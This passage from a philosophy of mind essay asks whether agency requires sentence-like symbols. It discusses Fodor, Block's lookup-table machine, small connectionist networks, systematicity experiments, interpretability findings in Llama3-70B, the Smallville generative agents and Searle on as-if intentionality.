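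This is a good defence of explicit representation. A player who believed in moving the queen early could reconsider after losing a few queens, or recommend the idea to a friend. The program can do neither, so it seems better to say it has a tendency than a belief.

But the same distinction causes trouble when we apply it to goals. Pettit's robot, which sets fallen bottles upright, may have no symbol that means "bottles should be upright", only machinery that levers up whatever it represents as a fallen bottle. In that case its goal is built in, like the rules of the chess program. Fodor would have to say that the robot has no desire about bottles, because he held that a desire causes behaviour only when a symbol with its content occurs. On the functional account the robot still has a goal, since it reliably works towards one result in varied circumstances. The functional account seems right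 about this, because adding a symbol for the goal would not change how the robot pursues it.

### Steering by a map

The chess program still has symbols for the board. The map theory of belief goes further and casts doubt on whether representations need to be like sentences. The idea is older than Fodor's work: the philosopher Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer, a phrase that Blumson, in *Mental Maps*, traces through several later writers, including Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson.

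A map has no basic units, and it carries many pieces of information at once. Moving a town two centimetres on the map changes its distance and direction from every other town. A creature that steered by such a map could believe that the river is north of the hill without storing that belief as a separate item.

Like "or" in the case of the creature outside the shed, "not" is hard to map. If a map has no bridge at some point on a river, there may be no bridge there, or the map-maker may never have surveyed that stretch. If we treat whatever is missing from the map as missing from the world, leaving the key off the map means that there is no key anywhere, so we still can't represent merely that the key is not in the shed. A map-maker could draw a crossed-out key on the shed and join alternative locations with a dotted line. But these marks don't work by spatial layout, and a map with enough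 of them begins to look like a notation with logical words.

Blumson argues that maps were never a real alternative to a language of thought, because the two have the same kind of structure. A map of Sydney can be part of a map of Australia or of the world, much as a word can occur in many sentences. With contour lines, a finite set of rules can cover an unlimited number of maps. One rule gives the height of a starting line, and another makes each neighbouring line a fixed interval higher or lower. Camp (2018) disagrees, arguing that sentences have a recursive structure, which maps show little sign of having, and that maps arrange their elements in a single whole without a hierarchy. She accepts, though, that many maps have a formal semantics and a logic.

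A map-using agent is a problem for the architectural requirement whether Blumson or Camp is right. If Blumson is right, the agent may satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, but only because that hypothesis is now so broad that it no longer requires anything like a computer's stored sentences. If Camp is right, the agent has structured representations that are not sentences, and can still use them to get where it wants to go.

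### Block's machine

Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether a system is intelligent depends on its inner workings as well as its behaviour. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being clever. He rejects the view that a system is intelligent if it can give sensible replies to whatever anyone types to it. That view descends from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

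Block imagines a machine that would pass an hour-long test in the following way.

1. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. English has finitely many words, so the list is finite. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
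3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The list would be enormous. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences to sort through.

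Block also describes a smaller version that stores a branching tree with just one reply to each thing the judge could say at each point, so only the judge's sentences multiply the possibilities. The tree needs 10¹⁵ replies for the judge's first remark, 10³⁰ more for the second and 10⁴⁵ more for the third. The sixth remark alone would require 10⁹⁰ replies, while the number of atoms in the observable universe is commonly estimated at about 10⁸⁰. Even at one atom per reply, the machine could not store enough replies for a few minutes of small talk.

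Nobody could build either version, but Block only needs the machine to be logically possible, because he is testing a claim about what intelligence is. He thinks that once we know how the machine works, it is obvious that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the cleverness belongs to the programmer who thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose games look brilliant but are no evidence that he is good at chess.

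Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. His example rules out only one kind of inner process, and he accepts that intelligent beings may process information in different ways. If we traded with Martians, wrote for their journals and enjoyed their films, he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because we discovered that their psychology worked differently from ours.

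The machine gives little support to the claim that an agent needs a classical architecture. It stores English sentences and finds them by their shape, which an ordinary computer could do. It falls short of a classical architecture only because it looks up each conversation so far as one long label, without using the structure of the sentences. A classicist can exclude the machine for that reason, but so can anyone who requires richer processing, whether or not that processing uses sentences.

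Dennett suggested amending the view that Block attacks, so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this concedes his point, since it restricts what may go on inside the system. He adds that the amendment is ambiguous. It could require a system only to postpone the explosion for long enough, in which case some economical version of his machine might qualify, or to avoid it altogether, in which case human beings might not qualify.

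### From conversation to action

A machine that only types is a weak test case for agency, but Block argues that a list of stored responses could also control a robot. An intelligent being could have senses of limited resolution, such as eyes that register the world as a grid of black and white dots. Such eyes could register only a finite number of pictures, and so a finite number of sequences of pictures in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a bodily response to each sequence.

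In *Four Challenges to Functionalism* (2007), Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson call such a robot Blockhead. They imagine a chip that lists every pattern of light, pressure and other stimuli that could reach a man called Jones over 150 years, and how he would respond to each. Blockhead would behave as Jones would in every possible situation. For example, if Jones would pick up a fallen bottle, so would Blockhead, whatever the bottle's size or position.

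Blockhead seems to count as an agent on the functional account, because it adjusts its behaviour to changes that bear on its apparent purposes, across as wide a range of settings as any person. Pettit has replied that his account already excludes Blockhead, because it requires an agent's representations to respond to the agent's circumstances.

Whether that reply works depends on what "responding" means. If it means only that the system behaves differently when circumstances differ, Blockhead responds perfectly. Pettit must mean that the system forms and changes representations as a result of what it encounters. But Blockhead has one active branch of its tree at any moment, determined by everything that has happened to it so far. If a bottle has just fallen over, a different branch is active than if it hadn't. A defender of Blockhead could call the active branch a representation of the fallen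 bottle.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson explain that Blockhead's later states do not develop out of its earlier ones, as thoughts must. Part of what makes a state the belief that if P then Q, for example, is that together with the belief that P, it tends to cause the belief that Q. In Blockhead, past events determine only which branch is active. The inputs and responses listed on that branch were all there from the start, and nothing since has affected them.

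An ordinary computer's design also determines what it would do in each of its possible states, so the difference between it and Blockhead seems to lie in how they use information. Suppose the bottle robot detects that a bottle is made of glass. It can record this once, and the record can then affect how hard it grips, where it puts the bottle and how fast it moves. When Blockhead encounters the same bottle, it switches to a branch on which someone has separately written a gentle grip, a safe place and a slow movement, so no single record inside Blockhead is responsible for all three.

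Pettit's reply succeeds if a representation has to play this kind of role, but that is a condition on inner organisation, which is what Block was arguing for. Pettit can accept this, since he already requires variable realisation, which the thermostat lacks. That requirement may not exclude Blockhead, however. We can explain the thermostat's behaviour more simply by its bending strip than by wants and beliefs. To explain Blockhead's behaviour, we need the table as well as the search procedure, and the table is far more complicated than a description of what Jones believes and wants.

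Pettit could instead say that Blockhead's programmers did all the responding when they imagined each situation and decided what Jones would do. That fits Block's story, but Block points out in a note that an identical machine could come into existence by cosmic accident. That machine would have no programmers and would be just as unintelligent, so the fault must lie in how the machine processes information.

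### Two small networks

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think their point about causes is part of the ordinary conception of belief. If so, that conception may include other conditions on what goes on inside a believer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that it includes a demanding condition, which some neural networks would not meet.

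They call the condition propositional modularity. In everyday explanations, we treat beliefs and desires as separate states, each with its own meaning, that can cause behaviour and other mental states. For example, we might say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. We also assume that a belief or desire can play a causal role on one occasion and not on another. Suppose Alice wants to send some emails and talk to her research assistant, and can do both at her office. She may go there only because she wants to talk to her assistant, even though wanting to send the emails would have been reason enough.

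Beliefs work the same way in inference. The butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. He infers the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a small neural network, Network A, in which nothing seems to fit this picture. A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences the next, and many units have a bias, a number added to their input. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual in networks of this type, Network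 A had 68 weights and five biases.

The researchers trained the network on 16 statements about animals, ten true and six false. They coded each statement as a row of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what the statement says about it. "Dogs have fur", for example, was 11000011 00001111. A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified some statements that were not in its training set, such as "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

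Network A had in some sense stored the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stored only that. Each answer depended on many weights and biases, each of which affected many answers. The researchers then trained Network B on the same statements plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new statement alone. In a more traditional model of memory, the new statement would be an extra, identifiable item.

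The argument runs as follows.

1. Beliefs, as we ordinarily understand them, are separate states that can be active on some occasions and inactive on others.
2. Networks like A contain no such states.
3. Therefore, if human memory works like Network A at the level psychologists study, people have no beliefs.

The conclusion holds only if human memory works that way, and Ramsey and colleagues take no position on whether it does. They expect Fodor and Pylyshyn to consider the conclusion absurd and reject such models for that reason.

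Critics looked for the missing beliefs elsewhere in the network. One suggestion was that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity that the statement produces in the four hidden units. But a person can hold that belief for years, and the pattern lasts only while the network processes the statement. Another suggestion was that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that this doesn't help with the Clouseau case. The same weights underlie all the network's dispositions, so it makes no sense to say that the disposition concerning the hotel helped cause an answer and the one concerning the train did not.

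They admit that the network might code statements separately in some way nobody had noticed, and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument. They are also right to call their networks toys. Network A sorts statements into true and false, but it has no goals and doesn't act on the information it stores. So it can show how a system might store information without separate beliefs, but not that an agent could do without them.

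### What ordinary talk of beliefs commits us to

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), Frances Egan accepts something like propositional modularity but denies that it requires brains or networks to be built in a particular way. She argues that even if a representation is spread across a network, it doesn't follow that the representation causes nothing. Ramsey and colleagues would need a separate argument for that conclusion.

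She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a distinct cause of the disease. The complicated chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry, but nobody concludes that the gene doesn't cause the disease. Similarly, a belief could be a distinct cause in everyday explanations even if a theory of networks has no single item that corresponds to it.

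Egan calls her view minimalism, and Frank Jackson and Pettit had defended a version of it earlier. On this view, when we say that someone believes something, we mean that she has an inner state with a certain meaning and with typical causes and effects, but we have no view about how that state is built. Egan supports this with evidence about children, who have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven but show no sign of having an opinion about whether beliefs are made of separate parts. Adults likewise agree widely about who believes what while knowing almost nothing about what beliefs are made of.

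This is persuasive about what people mean, but it doesn't fully answer the question about Clouseau. A geneticist can tell whether a particular gene contributed to a particular illness. If a network has beliefs about the hotel and the train, there should be a comparable way to tell which of them contributed to an answer. Perhaps someone could adjust the weights to remove only the information about the hotel, then check whether the network still drew the conclusion. Egan cites work by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel on a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over many connections. This suggests that a network may or may not meet the condition Ramsey and colleagues describe, and that looking for a physically separate part is the wrong way to check.

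Minimalism still allows that behaviour can mislead us. Egan describes a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists control it remotely. She denies that it acts on beliefs and desires, since its behaviour doesn't come from any of its own. No outsider controls Blockhead, so Egan would have to exclude it on the ground that its inner states don't cause one another as beliefs do. Her view seems to allow this, because it defines beliefs by their causes and effects.

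### Davies on concepts

Martin Davies argued in 1991 that the ordinary idea of a thinker requires more than this. His argument, which Egan presents in order to reject, is roughly as follows.

1. Someone who has the concept of a bachelor can infer that Oscar is unmarried from the fact that Oscar is a bachelor, and can do the same for Elmer.
2. We ordinarily take both inferences to come from one capacity, her mastery of the concept.
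3. Two inferences come from one capacity only if the same inner state explains both.
4. So a thinker must have, for each of her concepts, an inner state that does the same job in every inference involving it.
5. Networks that spread their representations over many units typically have no such states.
6. Therefore a being whose mind was a network of that kind would not be a thinker.

An observation by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky supports premise 5. In the networks he studied, the activity patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar resembled one another, but no single pattern for coffee occurred in all three.

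Davies's argument nearly commits common sense to a language of thought, because a state that recurs whenever someone thinks about bachelors resembles a word. Egan notes that the commitment is not complete, since such states need not combine to form a language. She accepts premises 1 and 2 but rejects premise 3, which she thinks philosophers have absorbed from classical theories of the mind. She thinks ordinary people have no opinion about what mastering a concept involves. Davies had warned that anyone who refused to put conditions on inner architecture would be a behaviourist. Egan replies that her minimalism avoids this, because it requires inner causes of the right sort but puts no conditions on how they are built.

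Davies has good reason to want a common explanation for the two inferences. Blockhead's table has unrelated entries for the conclusions about Oscar and Elmer, and if any inner arrangement were enough for mastering a concept, Blockhead would have mastered the concept of a bachelor. But Davies goes too far in requiring a common state. A shop may keep a customer's address in two databases that update each other. When she moves, a single change explains why both her parcels and her bills go to the new address, even though each relies on a different record.

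### Between "any inside" and "only symbols"

These cases leave several positions between the two extremes. The most permissive is what Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson call input-output functionalism. On this view, a system has a mind if it responds to inputs with the right outputs, however it does so, just as anything that turns small signals into correspondingly bigger ones is an amplifier. Most of the causes of its behaviour must be inside the system, which excludes puppets and Egan's remote-controlled robot. But the view still counts Blockhead as having a mind, which is a good reason to require more inner structure.

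Even Fodor suggested, in *The Language of Thought*, that image-like representations exist alongside sentence-like ones and interact with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such mixed views are widespread in cognitive science. A mixed view fits the evidence about people better than maps or sentences alone, because people both find their way around town and reason about what will happen if the concert is cancelled. It also makes it harder to argue that an agent must have sentence-like representations, because if some of a person's actions depend on other kinds, a simpler creature could have only those.

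The most defensible position seems to be that agency requires only that a system use information in a certain way. Its encounters with its surroundings must shape the representations that guide it, and what it learns once must be able to affect many of the things it does. Blockhead doesn't meet this requirement, but a creature with a good inner map does. Logical reasoners may need more structure, as Georges Rey argues, but they need it for logic rather than for agency. The bottle robot meets the requirement if its information about where a bottle is guides its wheels, grip and lift, whether it stores that information as a sentence, a map or a pattern across many units.

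## Neural networks as a test of the symbol requirement

A robot that stores what it knows as a pattern across many units may be able to act on that knowledge without using symbols. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network of such units could not be a mind like ours unless it was running a classical system. Neural networks could do very little at the time, but they can now hold conversations and carry out plans. Researchers can also look inside them for symbols, so the argument is now much easier to test.

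### How a network infers without symbols

Network A sorted statements about animals without looking up stored sentences. Its units only passed weighted signals to one another. A network can draw inferences in the same way.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The network has one unit labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and activity in the first unit activates the second. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form "P and Q", it writes P. The expression "A and B" on the tape has "A" as a part, and the machine's rule uses that part. The unit labelled "A and B" has no part that means A, although its label does, and the network would run the same way if someone swapped the labels. To infer C from "C and D", the network needs two more units and another connection, whereas the classical machine needs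 no new rule.

This argument is the same if a pattern across a thousand units replaces each unit, because the parts of the pattern need not mean anything by themselves.

Networks are also good at working from partial evidence, such as the sight of a cat half hidden by a sofa. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, describes networks in which units stand for features and connections act as constraints. A strong positive connection from "has feathers" to "can fly" means that things with feathers probably fly. Such a network can cope with missing information because it settles into the pattern of activity that best satisfies its constraints overall, even if it violates a few.

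### The dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain systematicity, the fact that people who can think one thought can also think its rearrangements.

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and a theory of the mind has to explain why.
2. Suppose a network has this ability because it contains structured symbols and processes that respond to their structure. Then it implements a classical system.
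3. Suppose it contains no such symbols. Then a network of the same type could just as easily represent one of the thoughts and not the other, so the theory leaves systematicity unexplained.
4. Either way, networks offer no alternative to the classical theory.

As *Systematicity redux* puts the challenge, a network theory has to explain systematicity without implementing a language of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to describing the brain's wiring as a network. They pointed out that the VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a network of parts that pass on excitation and switch at thresholds, yet it processes symbols. A neural network could therefore meet the architectural requirement by implementing a classical system.

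The dilemma is about minds like ours, and it has less force against simple agents. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animals to be systematic too, though they admit that this is an empirical question. For example, if an animal can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, they think it can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Even if they are wrong, and some animal can learn only one of these tasks, it might still find food in many settings and change course when a predator appears. Pettit's tests require an agent to cope with a suitable range of situations, but that range need not include every rearrangement of what the agent can represent.

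Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford accept that neural networks are implementations but deny that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), they argue that the hardware limits how the mind can work. Neurons are slow, so a mental process that takes less than a second has time for perhaps a hundred steps in a row. One way to add two numbers is to repeatedly subtract 1 from the first and add 1 to the second until the first reaches zero. Adding a million and a million this way takes a million steps, yet most people know the answer within a second, so they must be using a different method.

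Chater and Oaksford also give the example of damage to a network. If a network uses similar patterns for similar things, damage to its pattern for "apple" may lead it to retrieve "apricot". With arbitrary codes, even slight damage can make the item impossible to retrieve. Human errors often look more like the apricot case. Chater and Oaksford conclude that a psychologist can't describe the mind's symbols first and leave the hardware for later. If they are right, a brain could implement a classical system only approximately, and the architectural requirement would have to specify how close an approximation an agent needs.

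### Structure without separate parts

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma by giving networks structured representations that are not classical. His method represents each thing and each role as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and multiplies each thing's vector by the vector for its role.

Suppose John is (2, 1) and Mary is (1, 3). The role of the one who loves is (1, 1), and the role of the one who is loved is (1, −1).

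1. To put John in the loving role, multiply each of his numbers by each number of the role. This gives (2, 2, 1, 1).
2. Mary in the loved role gives (1, −1, 3, −3) in the same way.
3. Add the two lists. "John loves Mary" is (3, 1, 4, −2).
4. The same method gives (3, −1, 4, 2) for "Mary loves John".

Four units could hold either of these lists. The average of the first two numbers and the average of the last two together identify who does the loving. For "John loves Mary" the averages are 2 and 1, which stand for John. For "Mary loves John" they are 1 and 3, which stand for Mary. The same fixed set of connections could compute these averages for both thoughts.

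Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that such vectors don't have real parts. In a classical system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a compound symbol can't occur unless its parts do. But the list (3, 1, 4, −2) doesn't contain (2, 1). Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that because John's vector isn't present in the list, it can't cause anything.

This seems too strict. If later connections recover John's vector and the network acts on the result, then how the thought was put together has affected what the network does. To explain systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn needed operations that work the same way on every compound of a given form, and the averaging does. A classicist could reply that the network then implements a classical system, but this would require "classical" to cover symbols whose parts aren't present in them, and Fodor himself refused to use the word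 that broadly.

Smolensky also held that a thing's representation could vary with context, as in his coffee example. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this would ruin inference. For instance, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. But if "slower than" means something slightly different in each premise, the conclusion may not follow. The worked example avoids this problem because John's vector is the same in both roles.

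### Classical systems can have gaps too

Fodor and McLaughlin also complained that a network doesn't have to use Smolensky's method, and that a network using another method might not be systematic. But classical systems don't have to be systematic either. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation of why we can say both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" depends on a grammar in which any noun phrase can stand on either side of the verb. A classical machine could instead have one list of noun phrases that may come before "loves" and another of those that may come after it. If "John" is only on the first list and "the girl" only on the second, the machine can represent that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. It is still classical, because its symbols have parts and its rules operate on their form.

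The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa developed this objection at length. A classicist can plausibly answer that the machine with two lists is contrived, and that systematicity comes naturally to a classical system with a simple grammar. But the argument then depends on which abilities come naturally to each type of system, and for networks that depends on what they learn in training.

### Experiments on trained networks

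In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni described a network that seemed as systematic as people. They tested the network and human participants on a made-up language whose words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "wif" means a green circle, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new instructions. About 81% of their answers followed the rules exactly.

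Lake and Baroni trained the network on a long series of similar puzzles, changing the meanings of the words from one to the next. The network had to learn how to combine whatever meanings it was given, because it could not succeed by memorising what "dax" meant. It answered about 82% of the questions correctly on the test that people had taken. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, although this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training.

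In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found that this model struggled to learn rules even slightly different from those in its training. They conclude that no network has yet met the challenge. Their result is good evidence that the model learned something narrower than a general ability to combine meanings. But the model is a small network built for one type of puzzle, so the result is weak evidence about what much larger networks can do.

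Two reviews from 2025 disagree about how much progress neural networks have made. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* argues that networks still lack human-like systematicity. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* also finds a gap between networks and people, because small changes to the input can still affect a network unexpectedly, but judges the gap "smaller than ever before". It adds that people often use shortcuts instead of following rules, and that networks trained with Lake and Baroni's method match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. If so, a perfectly systematic machine would be a poor model of a person.

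Such tests measure behaviour, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is about representations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes the two. A network might give systematic answers without having systematic representations, or have such representations and still make mistakes, so researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out whether its representations are systematic.

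### Symbols inside a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Llama3-70B, an openly available language model. They gave it two examples of a pattern and the beginning of a third, such as "cup sky cup", "lamp dog lamp" and "tree pen". This pattern is ABA, so the correct continuation is "tree". If it were ABB, the continuation would be "pen". They chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. The model was right 95% of the time.

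They traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in a text to another.

1. Heads in the early layers register how each word relates to the others in its example. They represent the last word of "cup sky cup" as a repeat of the first word, whatever that word is.
2. Heads in the middle layers compare the examples and predict the role of the next word, in this case "repeat of the first word".
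3. Heads in the later layers look up which word has that role in the unfinished example and produce "tree".

The last step resembles what an ordinary program does when it uses a variable to find a stored value.

Yang and colleagues tested whether these heads produced the model's answers by copying activity from one run of the model into another. "Cup sky cup" and "sky cup cup" both end in "cup", but the last word repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. Copying activity from the early or middle heads shifted the model towards the other pattern. Copying activity from the later heads between two runs with the same pattern but different answers shifted the answer instead. Disabling heads gave further evidence that the model needed them for the task.

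*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports on networks that learned a similar task from scratch. Those trained with few words and few rules first solved it using simple statistics, and developed symbolic mechanisms only after much more training. The mechanisms did not depend on any special feature of the networks' design.

These results give Fodor some support. Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that in a classical system the structure of the symbols must cause the system's behaviour, and copying activity between runs is a good way to test for such causes. Yang and colleagues found representations of abstract roles that passed this kind of test. If networks tend to develop such mechanisms when they learn abstract rules, the reason may be that abstract reasoning is hard to do without them.

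But a role such as "repeat of the first word" is much simpler than a sentence. In a classical system, the symbol for "the shed is locked or the key is inside" contains the symbol for "the key is inside", and can itself be part of a longer symbol. The ABA task doesn't require this nested structure, so success at it can't show that the model has it. The networks trained from scratch also make it harder to claim that a mind simply is or isn't classical. They acquired their symbolic mechanisms through training, and some had already solved the task in another way. A network might be roughly classical when it follows abstract rules but not when it recognises a face.

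A single clear case of an agent without symbols would refute the claim that every agent must have them, but it would be consistent with Fodor's theory that people think in symbols. Such a case would be hard to confirm, because researchers who find no symbols in a network may have looked in the wrong place. Finding symbols in any number of agents would not establish that every agent must have them.

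### An agent with a written memory

Some AI systems contain symbols that anyone can read. A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) explains that developers turn a model into an agent by adding a program called a harness. The harness calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools, and keeps records between calls.

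In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss an early example, agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. The agents live in a simulated town called Smallville, and each has a file of English sentences. The file begins with a description of the agent's occupation, relationships and goals, and the program adds a sentence for each thing the agent observes. GPT-3.5, a language model, scores these sentences for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day, which it can revise if something unexpected happens. The program adds the conclusions and plans to the file too.

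One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs and desires under most leading theories. Some philosophers, such as Robert Stalnaker, define a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true, and the agent is disposed to do what would make the party happen. For Dennett, an agent has beliefs and desires if they make sense of its behaviour, and the goal of a party connects many conversations that would otherwise have little in common. Fodor required states that have meanings, have causal powers, and roughly fit our everyday generalisations about belief and desire. The sentences in the file appear to meet all three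 conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, and that "their language of thought is English!"

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some theories may deny that the agent has beliefs and desires. Psychofunctionalists define belief by the role it plays in human psychology, and the agent's internal workings may be too unlike ours to qualify. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain experiences, so on his view an agent without experience would be at most a borderline believer. If wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, an agent that can't have experiences wants nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires before we knew whether they were conscious. This fairly describes how we would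 treat the aliens, but it doesn't settle whether action requires experience.

The claim about English is hasty. A system could meet Fodor's three conditions without having a language of thought, because they don't require symbols with parts. Fodor also held that a thinker uses its inner code without having to interpret it. The Smallville program, however, passes sentences to the language model, which has to turn them into activity in its own units before it can draw any conclusion from them. The file therefore seems more like a diary, which a person can keep in English without thinking in English.

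Unlike most people who keep diaries, however, the agent would not remember yesterday if it lost its file, because the language model doesn't form lasting memories of what happens in the town. The agent is more like Otto, a character Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined in 1998. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and consults it wherever he goes. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook holds some of Otto's beliefs. If they are right, the agent's file could hold beliefs even though the agent's language of thought, if it has one, is outside the file.

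Much of what guides the agent is not in the file. For example, the file doesn't need to state that guests should receive invitations before a party, because the language model learned this in training. That information is spread across the model's weights, like Network A's information about dogs. If, as Fodor holds, a belief causes behaviour only through an explicit symbol, then either the model forms such a symbol when one is needed, or the agent has no belief about when to send invitations and only a tendency to send them in time.

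### Is the whole system partly classical?

The file meets the classical conditions on symbols, since English sentences have meaningful parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that a system is classical only if its operation depends on the structure of its symbols. Suppose the file contains "Ana will drive Ben to the party", and someone changes it to "Ben will drive Ana to the party". A capable agent would then ask Ben about the car, so the structure of the sentence affects what the system does. The language model produces this effect, since the harness only stores sentences and passes them on. The system therefore has a classical memory, but its reasoning is classical only if something like the mechanisms that Yang and colleagues found handles whole sentences.

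If the file holds the agent's beliefs and desires, the agent plausibly satisfies the minimal form of the language of thought hypothesis, which includes no claim about computation. Fodor's full theory also requires the agent to think by computing over the form of its symbols, and the file can't show that it does.

The file allows what happens on one day to affect what the system does on the next, and a memory made of pictures or maps could do this too. This is a simpler explanation than the one a defender of the architectural requirement might give, that the written symbols turn a language model into an agent. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) defends a view that fits the simpler explanation. On this view, what an agent does depends on its own history, the ways it can interact with its surroundings, and the surroundings themselves, and its actions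 change all of these in turn. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judge that the language models of the time were not agents, but that one might build an agent by combining the Smallville design with modules like those of Coscientist, an AI system for chemistry research. Their account does not require sentences, and it deliberately avoids requiring life or consciousness.

### Looking at behaviour and looking inside

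The case for calling the party planner an agent rests partly on what it does and partly on how it works. Philosophers and scientists often rely on one of these more than the other (Wong 2025, *Interrogating artificial agency*). Those who take an architectural approach start with clear examples of agents, find out what inner organisation makes their actions possible, and look for something similar in other systems. Those who take a behavioural approach watch a system as a field biologist would watch a new species, and ask whether it makes sense to treat the system as an agent.

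Wong thinks that neither studying architecture nor studying behaviour is enough. People who study architecture tend to treat whatever they find in humans or familiar animals as a requirement for all agents. Anyone who turns Fodor's theory of human thought into a condition on all agents runs this risk. People who study behaviour attribute agency too easily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people readily describe moving geometric shapes as agents. Language models make this problem worse because they learn from text by people who write about their goals. A model may produce the sentence "I want to give a party" only because people often write such things.

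Wong also argues that, however well something behaved, we would stop calling it an agent if we discovered that nothing inside it could support that description. Block's machine is an example.

Part of Wong's discussion of ChatGPT is out of date. Wong thought people doubted its agency partly because it did poorly on abstract reasoning puzzles, such as those in the ARC collection, but later models do much better on them. Anyone who still doubts that language models can be agents needs a different reason. Wong gives one that still applies, which is that we don't understand well how the models' architecture produces their behavior.

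Researchers can combine the two approaches by editing the Smallville file. Suppose they change the date of the party in the one sentence that records it, before the agent has made any plans. If the agent then puts the new date in its invitations, orders food for that day and turns up on time, one record is guiding many actions, which never happens in Blockhead. If the invitations change but the agent still arrives on the old date, what looked like a single belief was several unconnected pieces of information. Researchers can run a similar test on a network without a file by changing its internal activity, as Yang and colleagues did, so a system doesn't need written sentences to pass.

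## Searle's case that some things only behave as if they had goals

A system passes these tests if its inner records guide its actions in the right way. John Searle thought a system could pass every such test and still want nothing, behaving only as if it had goals.

### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares three remarks about thirst. A man who has drunk nothing all day says he is thirsty. After a dry week, he says his lawn is thirsty. He also says that the French words "j'ai grand soif" mean "I am very thirsty".

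The man's own thirst has intrinsic intentionality. He has a feeling that involves a desire to drink, however anyone describes him. The French sentence has derived intentionality. It does mean something, but only because of the people who use it. The lawn has as-if intentionality, which Searle insists is not a kind of intentionality. We call the lawn thirsty because it lacks water and we would be thirsty in its place.

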